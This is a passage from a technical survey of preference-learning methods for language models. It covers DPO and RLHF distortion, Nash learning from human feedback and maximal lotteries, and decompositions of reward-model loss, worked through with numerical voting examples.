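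All these figures are ratios, which can make small losses look large. Alipour and Goyal note that raters compare responses by differences in benefit, while distortion compares them by ratios. If everybody values one response at 0.01 and another at 0.001, the ratio is 10, although the worse response still gets 49% of the votes and gives each person only 0.009 less benefit. In the population with passionate fans of A, answering B reduces average benefit by a factor of 2.3, but only by 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 1. At η = 4.6, two responses that split the vote evenly can differ in average benefit by at most about 0.20. Ratios also require a meaningful zero, which cannot be determined from comparisons.

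### The penalty can make the loss much larger

When training penalises moving away from the reference policy, the fair benchmark is the best policy that is no further from the reference than the trained one. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF, and so of DPO, can then grow exponentially with sharpness.

1. Of all raters, 96% value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1. The other 4% value only B, at 1.
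2. Developers draw 99% of the compared responses from C, so almost every comparison that includes A or B sets it against C.
3. Both usually lose. B wins 4.9% of its comparisons with C, thanks to its few fans, and A wins 4.4%. B therefore gets the higher implicit reward, although 69% of raters prefer A to B.
4. The reference policy answers A or B half the time each and almost never answers C. The penalty puts C out of reach but lets the policy move freely between A and B.
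5. DPO moves to B, with an average benefit of 0.04. A would have given 0.19, nearly five times as much.

The score for C is right, and DPO would choose C without the penalty. With the penalty, the policy has to choose between the other two responses, which the fit describes worst because it is most accurate on comparisons with C. At η = 10, the same design gives a loss by a factor of about 600. But raters at that η would pick a worthless response over a perfect one only once in 22,000 comparisons, so the exponential growth is more a feature of the theory than a guide to likely losses.

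The distortion has no limit if developers choose pairs freely instead of drawing both responses independently from one pool. Suppose η = 4.6 and a small group values the first response in a chain at 1. The second response is worth 0.57 to that group and 1 to a new group 77% as large, and nobody else cares about either. The vote between them is even, but the second response has a third more average benefit. Later responses can repeat this pattern with further new groups, so average benefit grows by at least a third at every step. If raters compare almost only neighbours in the chain, DPO gives all the responses nearly equal scores, and small shifts in the votes can give the least beneficial response the highest score.

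Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues note that it oversamples new and highly ranked models. Its pairs therefore don't come from one fixed pool either.

### The 2026 reply

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared responses come from the reference policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers that question. It attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that raters compare and the responses that the reference policy gives. The paper measures this mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities in the two distributions. In a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion of RLHF grows as η × B, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match,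 the distortion is at most proportional to η, which is the best possible rate.

The two papers are compatible, because the exponential example samples C 99% of the time while the reference almost never produces it. The reply also clips the reward (caps its size) before optimising the policy, whereas Gölz and colleagues let the fitted rewards take any value. DPO has no separate reward model to clip, so the reply's guarantee does not automatically cover it.

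*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Because B is a logarithm, a mismatch by a factor of 20 gives a B of only 3, and a factor of 1,000 gives about 7. But extreme ratios are easy to reach with long answers. If the model that wrote the compared answers and the reference policy differ by only 0.1 in log-probability per token, a 500-token answer can have a log ratio of 50. Developers who sample their comparisons from the reference policy avoid this, but those who reuse another model's answers may not. The result also describes how fast the loss grows without specifying the constants, so it can't be compared numerically with the 2.34 for raters with a sharpness of 4.6.

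### Why DPO misses the average, and what it costs to hit it

DPO's derivation treats the share of votes for A as the logistic function of one reward gap. With several types of rater, the share is an average of logistic functions, which differs from the logistic function of the average gap. Suppose half the raters favour A by 2 and half favour B by 1, on a scale where sharpness is 1. The average gap is 0.5 in A's favour, which would give A 62% of the votes. The actual share is 57%, so DPO learns a gap of 0.30 instead.

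Shirali and colleagues correct for this with a term that depends on how much the gap varies between raters. If the true variation is known, the corrected gap in this example is 0.63, which overshoots but is closer to 0.5. Measuring the variation requires two labels from the same person. On this pair, two independent answers from one rater agree 70% of the time, compared with 51% for answers from two different raters, and the difference measures how much raters differ. People remember their earlier answers, so the method trains a model on labels the same rater gave to different comparisons, to predict how one rater would answer twice. In a simulation with 40 possible responses, DPO favoured compromises in the middle, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

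The average can be recovered exactly if every type of rater labels every pair, but the method discards most of the labels. Each type's odds of choosing A over B are exp(gap), so the odds that all types choose A rather than all choosing B are the product of these, or exp(sum of gaps). In the example the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, and dividing by the two types gives the correct average of 0.5. Shirali and colleagues therefore train only on pairs where all types agree, and multiply the implicit reward gap by the number of types.

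Unanimous pairs make up 32% of the data in this example. With ten types that are each evenly split, they make up 0.2%, so developers would need about 5,000 labels for each pair they could use. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference can recover the right policy only if it ignores every pair on which the types disagree.

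The test on Llama-3-8B leaves out this cost. It relabelled HH-RLHF using three simulated types of rater who cared only about length, and kept sampling labels for each pair until the types agreed. Agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% for ordinary DPO to 71.7%, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models. A cheaper method is to fit a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, then relabel the data and run ordinary DPO on it. This uses all the labels, but developers must know each rater's type and train several models.

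### Asking each rater for more

Gölz and colleagues' lower limit applies to every rule only when each rater gives a single label. When raters give two or more, it still applies to rules that rarely choose a response that loses to all the others, such as Borda and Nash learning. A rule that links each person's answers might do better. According to Halpern and colleagues, if rewards are modelled as weighted sums of features, two comparisons per rater are enough, under mild conditions, to identify the full mix of rater types. Developers could then optimise any objective, including egalitarian ones that a single comparison per rater cannot support.

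Letting raters choose the best of three responses also reveals more than pairwise comparisons do. If we add a response C, which every rater values the same as B, to the passionate-fans example with η = 4.6, all three pairs still split evenly. But when raters choose among all three, A gets 38% of the choices and B and C get 31% each, whereas indifferent raters would give each a third. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showing that, under suitable conditions, best-of-three choices identify raters' preferences almost completely. They add that the time a rater takes to answer can also indicate how strong the preference is.

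Longer lists help only if the method uses the choices well. Alipour and Goyal show that counting first choices can do far worse than Borda, because raters who like several responses split their votes among them. Suppose there are 50 responses and η is 4.6. If 3% of raters value one response at 1 and the other 49 at 0, while the remaining 97% value that response at 0 and the other 49 at 1, the minority's response gets the most first choices, although any of the others would give 32 times the average benefit.

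## Do game-theoretic methods avoid these limits?

Some of DPO's limits come from giving each response a single score, so one remedy is to drop it. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed training a model to predict p(y over y') from both responses, then looking for a policy whose answers raters prefer to those of any rival policy. The method chooses a majority winner whenever one exists, and it handles cycles without an arbitrary choice. But it doesn't measure how strongly people feel, and without a penalty it can give a minority's preferences no weight.

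Besides their argument from cycles, Munos and colleagues proved that scores depend on sampling, as in the earlier examples, whenever preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. A prediction for a pair of responses does not depend on sampling, at least with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, because it concerns only the two responses the rater compares.

### The game

Two players each choose a policy for the same prompt. Each policy produces a response, and a randomly drawn rater picks the better one. A player's payoff is the chance of winning:

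P(π over π') = average of p(y over y'), with y drawn from π and y' from π'

Nash learning looks for the policy with the best worst-case payoff. No policy can guarantee more than an even chance of winning, because the opponent can always copy it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy does guarantee an even chance. When both players use such a policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching.

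Voting theorists have studied the same object since the 1960s as the maximal lottery, a probability mix of responses that no other mix beats in expected majority margin. The margin of y over y' is p(y over y') − p(y' over y), or 2p(y over y') − 1, so a mix with the best worst-case margin also has the best worst-case chance of winning. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the two concepts coincide even if some raters are indifferent, provided those raters pick each response equally often.

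### A cycle with unequal margins

Suppose 20 voters rank three responses: 5 rank them A > B > C, 8 rank them B > C > A, and 7 rank them C > A > B. Then 60% prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and 75% prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle with margins of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

Let a, b and c be the equilibrium probabilities. No response may have a positive margin against the mix, or the opponent would play it. The mix breaks even against itself, so every response that it uses must break even too:

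- A beats B by 0.2 and loses to C by 0.5, so 0.2b − 0.5c = 0.
- B beats C by 0.3 and loses to A by 0.2, so 0.3c − 0.2a = 0.
- C beats A by 0.5 and loses to B by 0.3, so 0.5a − 0.3b = 0.

The first equation gives b = 2.5c and the second gives a = 1.5c. The probabilities sum to 1, so c is 0.2, a is 0.3 and b is 0.5. The table compares this mix with DPO, assuming a uniform reference policy and equal numbers of comparisons for each pair.

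| Response | Voters who rank it first | Borda score | DPO, β = 0.1 | Equilibrium, no penalty | Equilibrium, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| B | 40% | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| C | 35% | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

DPO favours C because C beats A by a large margin, although 65% of voters prefer B to C. The equilibrium gives C the lowest probability. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C's large win over A raises the probability of B, which beats C.

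Munos and colleagues solve a similar cycle and argue that the mix reflects the diversity of human preferences better than a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response. The mix does give all three answers some probability, but not in proportion to their support, since A gets more than C even though fewer voters rank it first. An answer's probability can also fall when more voters prefer it. A's probability would have been higher, at 0.33, if only 55% of voters had preferred A to B.

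### Bradley-Terry preferences

If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and there is no penalty, the equilibrium is to always give the response with the highest reward. That response beats every other more than half the time. A policy that sometimes gives a different one loses on balance to an opponent who always gives the best, so it cannot be an equilibrium. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, Nash learning always answers A, as DPO does when beta falls to zero. The same argument applies whenever one response beats all the others, even if Bradley-Terry does not hold.

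In practice the game includes a penalty on each player for leaving the reference policy. The equilibrium is then unique, and it satisfies

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp( P(y over π)/β ) / Z

where P(y over π) is the chance that y beats a response from the equilibrium policy itself, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from game theory in which players choose better options more often but not always. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference and a beta of 0.1, it gives probabilities of 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02, whereas RLHF gives A more than 0.9999. So even with Bradley-Terry preferences the two methods have different optima once the penalty is there. As with IPO, part of the difference is scale.

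IPO's optimum has the same formula as the Nash equilibrium, except that it uses the win rate against a fixed set of comparison responses. If training keeps drawing those responses from the current policy, the two formulas become the same. Munos and colleagues cite a finding by Calandriello and colleagues that online IPO approximates the Nash equilibrium. A DPO-style method can therefore aim for this equilibrium, but not by training on a dataset collected once.

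When the policy class is restricted, the policy with the highest average reward can lose to another policy more often than it wins, even if Bradley-Terry holds exactly. In another example from Munos and colleagues, relabelled here, A, B and C have rewards of 2.20, 0.69 and 0, and the policy must always make C twice as likely as A. The highest average reward, 0.73, comes from answering A a third of the time and C otherwise. Always answering B gives a reward of 0.69 but beats that policy in 50.5% of comparisons. They conclude that maximising reward can disagree with any reasonable notion of optimising preferences. That seems too strong, because if the rewards measure real benefit, the policy that wins slightly more often is worse.

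### Training towards the equilibrium

A linear program can find the equilibrium for a handful of responses, but a language model needs an iterative method. The obvious method is to switch repeatedly to the best reply to the previous policy, but if preferences form a cycle, the model moves from A to C to B and back to A without ever settling. For many standard algorithms, only the average of all past policies is sure to converge, and storing and sampling from many past versions of a large model takes a lot of storage and compute.

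Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm, Nash-MD, whose current policy converges. Each step has three parts, with a step size η.

1. Blend the current policy with the reference, by multiplying π(y) to the power 1 − ηβ by π₀(y) to the power ηβ and rescaling.
2. Find each response's chance of beating a response from this blend.
3. Multiply each response's probability in the blend by exp(η × that chance), and rescale.

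They proved that after T steps, with a suitably shrinking η, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At a beta of 0.1, the bound reaches 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. The proof assumes exact win rates and a table with a free entry for every response. For real models they use reinforcement learning instead, where the reward is the predicted chance of beating an answer from the opponent. They also blend the two models one word at a time, because sampling whole answers from the true blend is impractical. They leave the effect of this shortcut to future work.

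Their experiment on summaries of forum posts used another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The best Nash-MD model trained against a mixture of its current self and a small share of the starting model, and it beat an RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons. A model trained by pure self-play won 48.9%, and one trained only against the starting model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that either approach is better, since the quality of the two learned models also matters and they did not tune each method.

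Self-play preference optimisation (SPO), by Swamy and colleagues, is a closely related method. It draws several answers to a prompt from the current policy, sets each answer's reward to its average chance of beating the others, and updates the policy with a reinforcement learning step. It returns the average of the policies from all steps.

### The Jackpot experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared SPO with RLHF on their colour vote, using Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters, without instruction tuning. The prompt asked for the model's favourite colour. For each population of voters, they generated 2,048 labels, drawing two colours and one voter for each label. They trained one copy of the model as a reward model, a second with PPO against that reward model, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model, and a third with SPO on the same labels.

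| Voters | RLHF's answer | SPO's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same five, choosing only between red and blue | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three whose rankings form a cycle | Green, almost always | Each colour about a third of the time |

These results match the theory, including RLHF's switch from blue to red when green is added to the vote. In the cycle, RLHF's objective does not favour green, so chance differences in training presumably produced that result.

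The test is easy for the game-theoretic method. SPO directly used the share of voters in the data who preferred one colour to the other instead of learning a preference model, which is possible with three one-word answers but not with essays. The researchers also drew 10% of each SPO batch uniformly from the three colours, which kept all three in training. The experiment confirms that the two objectives have different optima, but provides little evidence about which would work better on unfamiliar text.

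Maximal lotteries can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the cycle with 20 voters, A is always chosen when A and B are the only options. Adding C makes B more likely than A, 0.50 against 0.30, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also conclude that maximal lotteries satisfy the condition, because adding green left SPO's answer unchanged, but green beats no other option in that vote. They cite a theorem by Brandl and Brandt, which shows something weaker. Under certain assumptions, maximal lotteries come from the only rule for ranking mixes of responses that meets versions of Arrow's conditions. The group ranking that this rule produces can contain cycles, which Arrow's theorem does not allow.

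### What the equilibrium guarantees

The equilibrium does repair several failures of DPO's implicit Borda rule.

If a majority prefers one response to each alternative, the equilibrium selects it, however rarely developers sampled it. Otherwise, the equilibrium contains only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues think this second guarantee matters more for language models, since no single summary of the French Revolution will beat all others but a group of good summaries might. The guarantee weakens as the Smith set grows, and among all possible texts the set could be very large.

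Exact copies of a response do no harm, unlike in DPO. If B appears twice in the 20-voter example, the two copies split B's probability of 0.5 in any proportion, and the probabilities of A and C don't change.

The equilibrium also has the best possible worst-case average benefit. Halpern and colleagues report that this still holds with a penalty, for any reference policy and any beta, compared with policies that move no further from the reference. But in the earlier tie between a few passionate fans and a lukewarm majority, every mix of the two answers is an equilibrium.

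### Narrow majorities and near-copies

If 51% of raters prefer A to B, the Nash equilibrium without a penalty always answers A, and the other 49% never see the answer they prefer. If support for A falls by two points, it always answers B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a near-tie to criticise both Nash learning and RLHF. Munos and colleagues had praised the equilibrium for changing smoothly as the population changes, which is true of the preference cycle they described but not of this two-answer case.

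The penalty replaces the jump with a gradual change. With a uniform reference and a beta of 0.1, the penalised equilibrium gives A a probability of 0.52, while DPO gives it 0.60. So how a method treats minority preferences depends at least as much on beta as on whether it solves a game or fits a score.

Near-copies are still a problem for the same reason. Halpern and colleagues note that adding one can change the lottery, however close the copy is. Suppose 50.5% of voters prefer blue to red, so the equilibrium is always blue. Developers then add a slightly different red that ties with the old red and that 50.5% of voters prefer to blue. Red now takes all the probability, although hardly anyone's opinion has changed.

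### Errors in the preference model

Everything so far assumes that the preference probabilities are known. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Munos and colleagues' analysis also makes this assumption, and that later work by Ye and colleagues covers preference models chosen from a finite class. For 1,000 responses, a reward model must produce 1,000 scores, while a preference model must produce 499,500 probabilities, one for each pair of responses, and most pairs will have no labels.

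Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, worked out which payoff errors can stop the game from picking the majority winner. They replace the payoff p with any function of p, which can represent a deliberate choice of payoff or a model's systematic mistakes. The game picks the majority winner in every case if and only if the payoff for a win is at least the payoff for a tie and the payoff for a loss is below it. The model's probabilities can be badly wrong, as long as it gets each majority right and treats a response as tied with itself.

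For payoffs that are continuous at a tie, staying inside the Smith set also requires the predictions for y over y' and y' over y to sum to 1. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use do not guarantee this.

In a small example built on the one in their proof, A, B and C form a cycle with 2/3 majorities, and each beats D with 55%. A model predicts every contest with D correctly, but inside the cycle it gives the first-listed response 0.60 when it should be 0.67, and 0.20 when it should be 0.33. It still gets every majority right. Under these predictions, the first player facing an opponent who mixes A, B and C equally wins (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.20)/3, or 43%, by playing any of the three, and 45% by playing D. The policy with the best worst case is therefore always to answer D, which loses to every other response. Averaging the model's predictions over both orders of each pair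 removes the problem here, since the cycle's probabilities become 0.70 and 0.30.

Someone using the game must also choose how to weigh votes, because more than one payoff is defensible. The probability p, its log-odds and a payoff that records only who won the majority all satisfy Shi and colleagues' conditions, but in the 20-voter cycle they give B probabilities of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.33 respectively.

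### Matching the spread of opinion

Xiao and colleagues want a model to reproduce the division of opinion. For Bradley-Terry preferences, their target makes each response's probability proportional to exp(r(y)). Shi and colleagues proved that no game of a natural kind has this target as its unique equilibrium in every case. The theorem covers games in which the payoff for a pair is a smooth function of the ratio between the two target probabilities, which is all that can be learned from a pairwise comparison, and a response paired with itself always earns the same fixed payoff. They did find a payoff that works, but it depends on the total number of possible responses, which is enormous and unknown for a language model.

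They call this a fundamental limitation of game-theoretic alignment, but the theorem covers only games without a penalty. With a penalty, Bradley-Terry preferences and log-odds as the payoff, the game separates into two independent RLHF problems, one for each player. If beta is also 1 and the reference policy is uniform, the equilibrium and DPO's optimum both match the target exactly. Real reference policies are far from uniform, so this result has little practical use, but it shows that the obstacle is the lack of a penalty and not the game itself.

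Kim and colleagues start from the raters instead. Their axiom of population-proportional alignment requires each response's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of raters who rank it first. A second axiom limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, so that no group can get its favourite response every time unless it includes every rater. Maximal lotteries violate both axioms, because a bare majority can get its favourite response every time without misreporting. The Borda rule also violates both.

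The simplest rule that satisfies both is to pick a rater at random and give that rater's favourite answer. No method that learns only from pairwise comparisons can follow this rule exactly, because these comparisons do not always reveal raters' first choices. Kim and colleagues' method therefore works out which first-choice shares are compatible with the data and builds a policy close to them.

Pairwise data can sometimes determine what share of voters ranks each response first. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it in every pair, so its share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest win rate. In the 20-voter cycle, this caps A at 25%, B at 40% and C at 35%. These caps sum to 100%, so they must be the true shares. If there are three responses and every pair splits evenly, each cap is 50%, and many divisions of first choices remain possible.

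The proportionality axiom counts only first choices, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so it ignores how much everyone else dislikes an answer. If 10% of raters rank an offensive answer first, a strictly proportional policy gives that answer 10% of the time. Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing the majority winner, because any probability given to a minority's favourite has to come from the winner's. Kim and colleagues use an adjustable setting to move the policy between the two, which leaves developers to decide how much a minority's first choice should count.

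## Can the sources of error be separated?

DPO can go wrong through its loss, its network, its labels or its implicit voting rule, and most papers study one of these while holding the others fixed. Mohri and Zhong defend this approach in their own work, saying that they address the inconsistency of the learning objective and leave the aggregation rule and the preference model to others. Halpern and colleagues argue that when raters truly disagree, fitting a reward also involves a tradeoff between their preferences, and that the training objective alone is not enough to judge whether that tradeoff is good.

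Changing either the loss or the voting rule risks changing the other, though both positions treat them as separate. DPO ranks responses by Borda score because it minimises the logistic loss. In the three-colour vote, minimising the logistic loss puts red ahead of blue by 0.31. Minimising the hinge loss, one of the alternatives that Mohri and Zhong analyse, ties red and blue, with both ahead of green by 1.

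The voting problem also contributes to the minimizability gap in Mohri and Zhong's bounds. In the earlier cycle, two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best single set of scores makes all three equal, for a loss of 0.693 per pair. A separate model for each pair would reach 0.637. The gap is 0.057. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that no single score can capture cyclic preferences, and set such cases aside.

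### Capacity, structure and sampling

Wills and colleagues try to separate the sources within one bound. Measured against the best function that can give each pair its own prediction, they show that

excess loss ≤ capacity term + triangle-curl/24 + sampling term

The first two terms make up the earlier bound. A larger network shrinks the capacity term and leaves the triangle-curl term unchanged. The sampling term is the error from having a limited number of labels, and more labels shrink only this term. A larger network can increase it, because a more flexible network fits chance patterns in the data more easily. Wills and colleagues leave open how best to balance the capacity and sampling terms.

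These are upper limits, so they do not show how much of a model's actual loss comes from each source. Suppose scores must lie between −1 and 1 and developers have 100,000 labelled pairs. At 95% confidence, one part of the sampling term alone is

2 × log(1 + e²) × √(log 40 / 200,000) = 0.018

That is about 12 times the structural limit of 0.0015 for the earlier example, in which 60% of raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. A value that large would allow a shortfall of 19 percentage points in accuracy. A developer could not tell from these numbers whether to collect more labels or change the preference model.

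### An exact split

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (June 2026), Jing Dong, Yaoliang Yu and Pascal Poupart replace the bound with an equation. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, its representation, and computes a score from that list. Responses with the same representation must get the same score, so the representation sorts responses into groups.

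Let p be the true preference probability for a pair, and q the model's prediction. Let m be the average of p over all pairs drawn from the same two groups. Then

excess loss = average KL(p, m) + average KL(m, q)

The first term, the representation loss, is the information lost by merging responses that raters distinguish. The second, the agreement cost, is the mismatch between the merged preferences and the scores.

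1. The excess loss on a pair is KL(p, q), an average of log-ratios of true to predicted probabilities.
2. Each log-ratio splits in two, since log(p/q) = log(p/m) + log(m/q).
3. The model's prediction q depends only on the groups, and so does m. Averaging over all pairs from the same two groups therefore replaces p by m in the weight on log(m/q).
4. What remains is KL(p, m) plus KL(m, q).

Now apply this to the 2/3 cycle. If the representation distinguishes A, B and C, then m equals p and the representation loss is zero. The best scores are equal, so the model predicts 0.5 for each pair, and the agreement cost is

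(2/3) × log(4/3) + (1/3) × log(2/3) = 0.192 − 0.135 = 0.057

per pair of different responses. The units are nats, which are units of information based on natural logarithms.

Suppose instead that the representation merges A and C. A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, so the merged group beats B exactly half the time. Equal scores fit this perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero. The representation loss is now KL(2/3, 1/2), which is again 0.057. The model makes the same predictions and has the same loss in both cases, but the equation attributes the loss to conflicting preferences in one case and to a poor representation in the other.

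A richer representation would not lower the loss here, though someone who saw only the second result might build one. If the preferences instead follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the representation merges B and C, the representation loss is 0.049, and distinguishing B from C removes all of it.

### Do the two parts trade off?

Dong and colleagues argue that a richer representation lowers the representation loss but raises the agreement cost. Their proof is about lower bounds on the two terms.

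The representation loss is at least 2e, where e is the average squared difference between p and m. Splitting groups can only reduce e. The agreement cost is at least a constant times the weighted probability that three random responses form a cycle in the merged preferences. That probability is at least K − 3e/δ², where K depends mainly on how common cycles are in the true preferences and the margin δ sets how pronounced a cycle must be to count. This lower bound rises as e falls.

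The second limit is very weak in the 2/3 cycle. With δ at 1/12, the largest value that still counts this cycle, K is 0.049. When the representation merges A and C, e is 0.0185 and the lower limit on the cycle probability is −7.95, which every probability exceeds. The limit becomes positive only when the typical error in the merged probabilities falls to about one percentage point. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the cycle probability may not rise steadily, but they state without qualification in their abstract that a richer representation enlarges the agreement cost.

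An agreement cost above zero does not prove that raters disagree, because it can arise even when they all have the same reward function. Suppose nine responses, numbered 1 to 9 from worst to best, have rewards 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 45, and comparisons between them are labelled according to Bradley-Terry. If a representation merges the responses into the groups {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}, the first group beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in 55% of comparisons. These merged preferences form a cycle with an agreement cost of about 0.006 per pair of groups. The agreement cost falls to zero under a representation that distinguishes all nine responses.

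Splitting a representation's groups into smaller ones cannot raise the lowest achievable total loss, because any scores available to the coarser model are also available to the finer one. The theorem's trade-off, in which the largest representation may be worse, applies only to a restricted set of scores, whose predictions for each pair may not be more extreme than m. Dong and colleagues call this restriction mild, but it excludes the DPO optimum for the order in which every majority is 60%, because DPO predicts 63% for A over C.

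### The extension to DPO and the experiments

DPO's implicit reward for a response is the sum of one term per token (a unit of text). Dong and colleagues show that the reward splits the same way when the representation consists of the features the model computes after each token. They also prove that if these features distinguish every partial response, the token-by-token sum does not limit the scores any further.

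However, their lower limit for DPO wrongly uses 8e for the representation loss, where the main text has 2e. In the cycle with A and C merged, 8e is 0.148, but the actual excess loss is 0.038 on the same scale, which includes draws that pair a response with itself. The correct term, 2e, is 0.037.

The experiments used synthetic preferences and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). For the real data, the researchers obtained representations from pretrained sentence encoders. At each dimension, they grouped items with the same representation and fitted one score per group. As the dimension grew, the representation loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

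The middle minimum is weaker evidence than it looks. The total could not have risen if the groups were nested and the fit was exact, so the rise must have a cause such as an unfinished fit or groups that were not nested. Overfitting in the usual sense does not explain it, because the researchers measured the loss on the full dataset instead of on held-out comparisons.

The DPO results have a further problem, because they come from averaging a fixed policy's implicit rewards within each group, without retraining the policy at each dimension. Averaging can cancel out the policy's mistakes and make a coarse representation look better. Suppose a policy gives A, B and C implicit rewards of 1, 0 and −1 in the 2/3 cycle. Merging A and C averages all the rewards to zero, for an excess loss of 0.057, while keeping the three responses separate gives 0.28. The coarse version has a lower loss only because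 the policy's scores were bad, and retraining the fine version would bring its excess loss down to 0.057 too.

Dong and colleagues also ask whether training the representation and the reward together would find the best balance. In their model, each round makes high-reward responses more common in the data before the next fit. They prove that this process can settle only where all remaining responses have the same reward, which they call a degenerate point. But if the reward is accurate, the process may settle there because only the best response is left. In their simulation, the total loss rose over ten rounds. The model has no penalty for leaving the reference policy, so it does not describe DPO on a fixed dataset.

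### One loss, several explanations

The three analyses can assign the same loss to different causes. The table shows each model's lowest possible loss, in nats per pair of different responses, when raters compare all pairs equally often. The one-parameter policy is Gopalan and colleagues' example, in which the scores of A, B and C must be t, −t and 0.

| Preferences and model | Excess loss | Dong and colleagues | Wills and colleagues | Mohri and Zhong's minimizability gap |
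|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 cycle, all responses distinct | 0.057 | Agreement | Structure | 0.057 |
| 2/3 cycle, A and C merged | 0.057 | Representation | Structure | 0.038 |
| Rewards 2, 1, 0; B and C merged | 0.049 | Representation | Capacity | 0.012 |
| Rewards 2, 1, 0; one-parameter policy | 0.14 | Agreement | Capacity | 0.14 |

The difference is clearest for the one-parameter policy, where the preferences fit Bradley-Terry perfectly and a larger network would remove the whole loss. Dong and colleagues' equation still counts that loss as agreement cost, because the policy can distinguish the three responses and the equation assigns every limit on the scores to that term except a failure to distinguish responses. Mohri and Zhong's gap is smaller than the excess loss when a model merges responses, because their baseline is the best model in the class, so the gap excludes any loss that every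 model in the class must have on a given pair.

Of the three splits, Wills and colleagues' is the most useful for deciding whether a larger network would help, because its structural term depends on the preferences and on how responses are sampled, but not on the network. The split attributes the loss from the cycle to structure, whichever responses the model merges. Its weakness is that it gives only bounds on the size of each part.

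### The case for separation, and its limit

Separating the causes helps developers avoid remedies that cannot work. In the 2/3 cycle, the three scores stay equal regardless of the size of the margin, the size of the network or the number of labels. A preference model that assigns more than one number to each response can fit the cycle. In the one-parameter example, adding raters would only make the estimate of the wrong policy more precise, while a more flexible policy would solve the problem.

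But some failures occur only when two causes are present. Halpern and colleagues stress that fitting a restricted class of rewards can reverse a unanimous preference that the unrestricted rule preserves, as with answers C and D in the earlier example about length and accuracy. D would have come first if the scores had been unrestricted, or if all the labels had come from any one of the five raters. The reversal requires both disagreement among raters and a restricted class, so it makes no sense to assign each a share of the error.

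This interaction weakens Mohri and Zhong's division of labour more than it weakens Halpern and colleagues' position. Even when a voting rule is proven to have good properties, a guarantee about the loss for a restricted class does not ensure that the network approximating the rule has them too.

### Smaller margins on controversial pairs

Mohri and Zhong distinguish between sources of error, but one of their suggestions mixes them. Citing Gölz and colleagues' work on distortion, they suggest that their method, SA-DPO, might reduce the loss of average benefit by giving controversial pairs smaller margins, but they did not test this. SA-DPO sets its margins by embedding distance, which does not measure controversy, so two essays that divide raters may be far apart and get a large margin.

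Setting margins by controversy would be better than using a uniform margin, because margins exaggerate narrow majorities. On a pair that splits 51 to 49, ordinary DPO learns a gap of 0.04 in implicit reward, and a margin of 2 raises this to 0.17. With a uniform reference and a beta of 0.1, the majority's answer gets a probability of 0.60 without the margin and 0.84 with it. Removing the margin from such pairs would undo the exaggeration, but it would only return the policy to what ordinary DPO already produces.

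Smaller margins also could not help when the votes of a few people who strongly prefer one answer balance those of a majority who slightly prefer the other. The vote is then even, so the two answers have equal scores at any margin. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound on distortion also applies to rules that set margins from vote shares.

With three or more responses, changing the margins can change the ranking, though not necessarily for the better. In the three-colour vote, everyone prefers red to green, and the other two pairs split 60 to 40. Red's lead over blue is 0.31 in ordinary DPO and 0.41 with a margin of 2 on every pair. It grows to 0.80 if only the unanimous pair has that margin. Smaller margins on the contested pairs therefore favour red, the compromise option, more strongly than DPO does.

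Whether this raises average benefit depends on how much each voter values each option, which the votes do not record. Suppose the two voters who rank red first value red at 1 and blue at 0, and the other three value blue at 1. If those three value red at 0.9, red's average benefit is 0.94 and blue's is 0.60, so the larger lead for red is an improvement. If they value red at 0.1, red's average is 0.46 and the larger lead is harmful. Developers would also need several labels on each pair to find out which pairs are controversial.

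## What changes if there is a correct answer?

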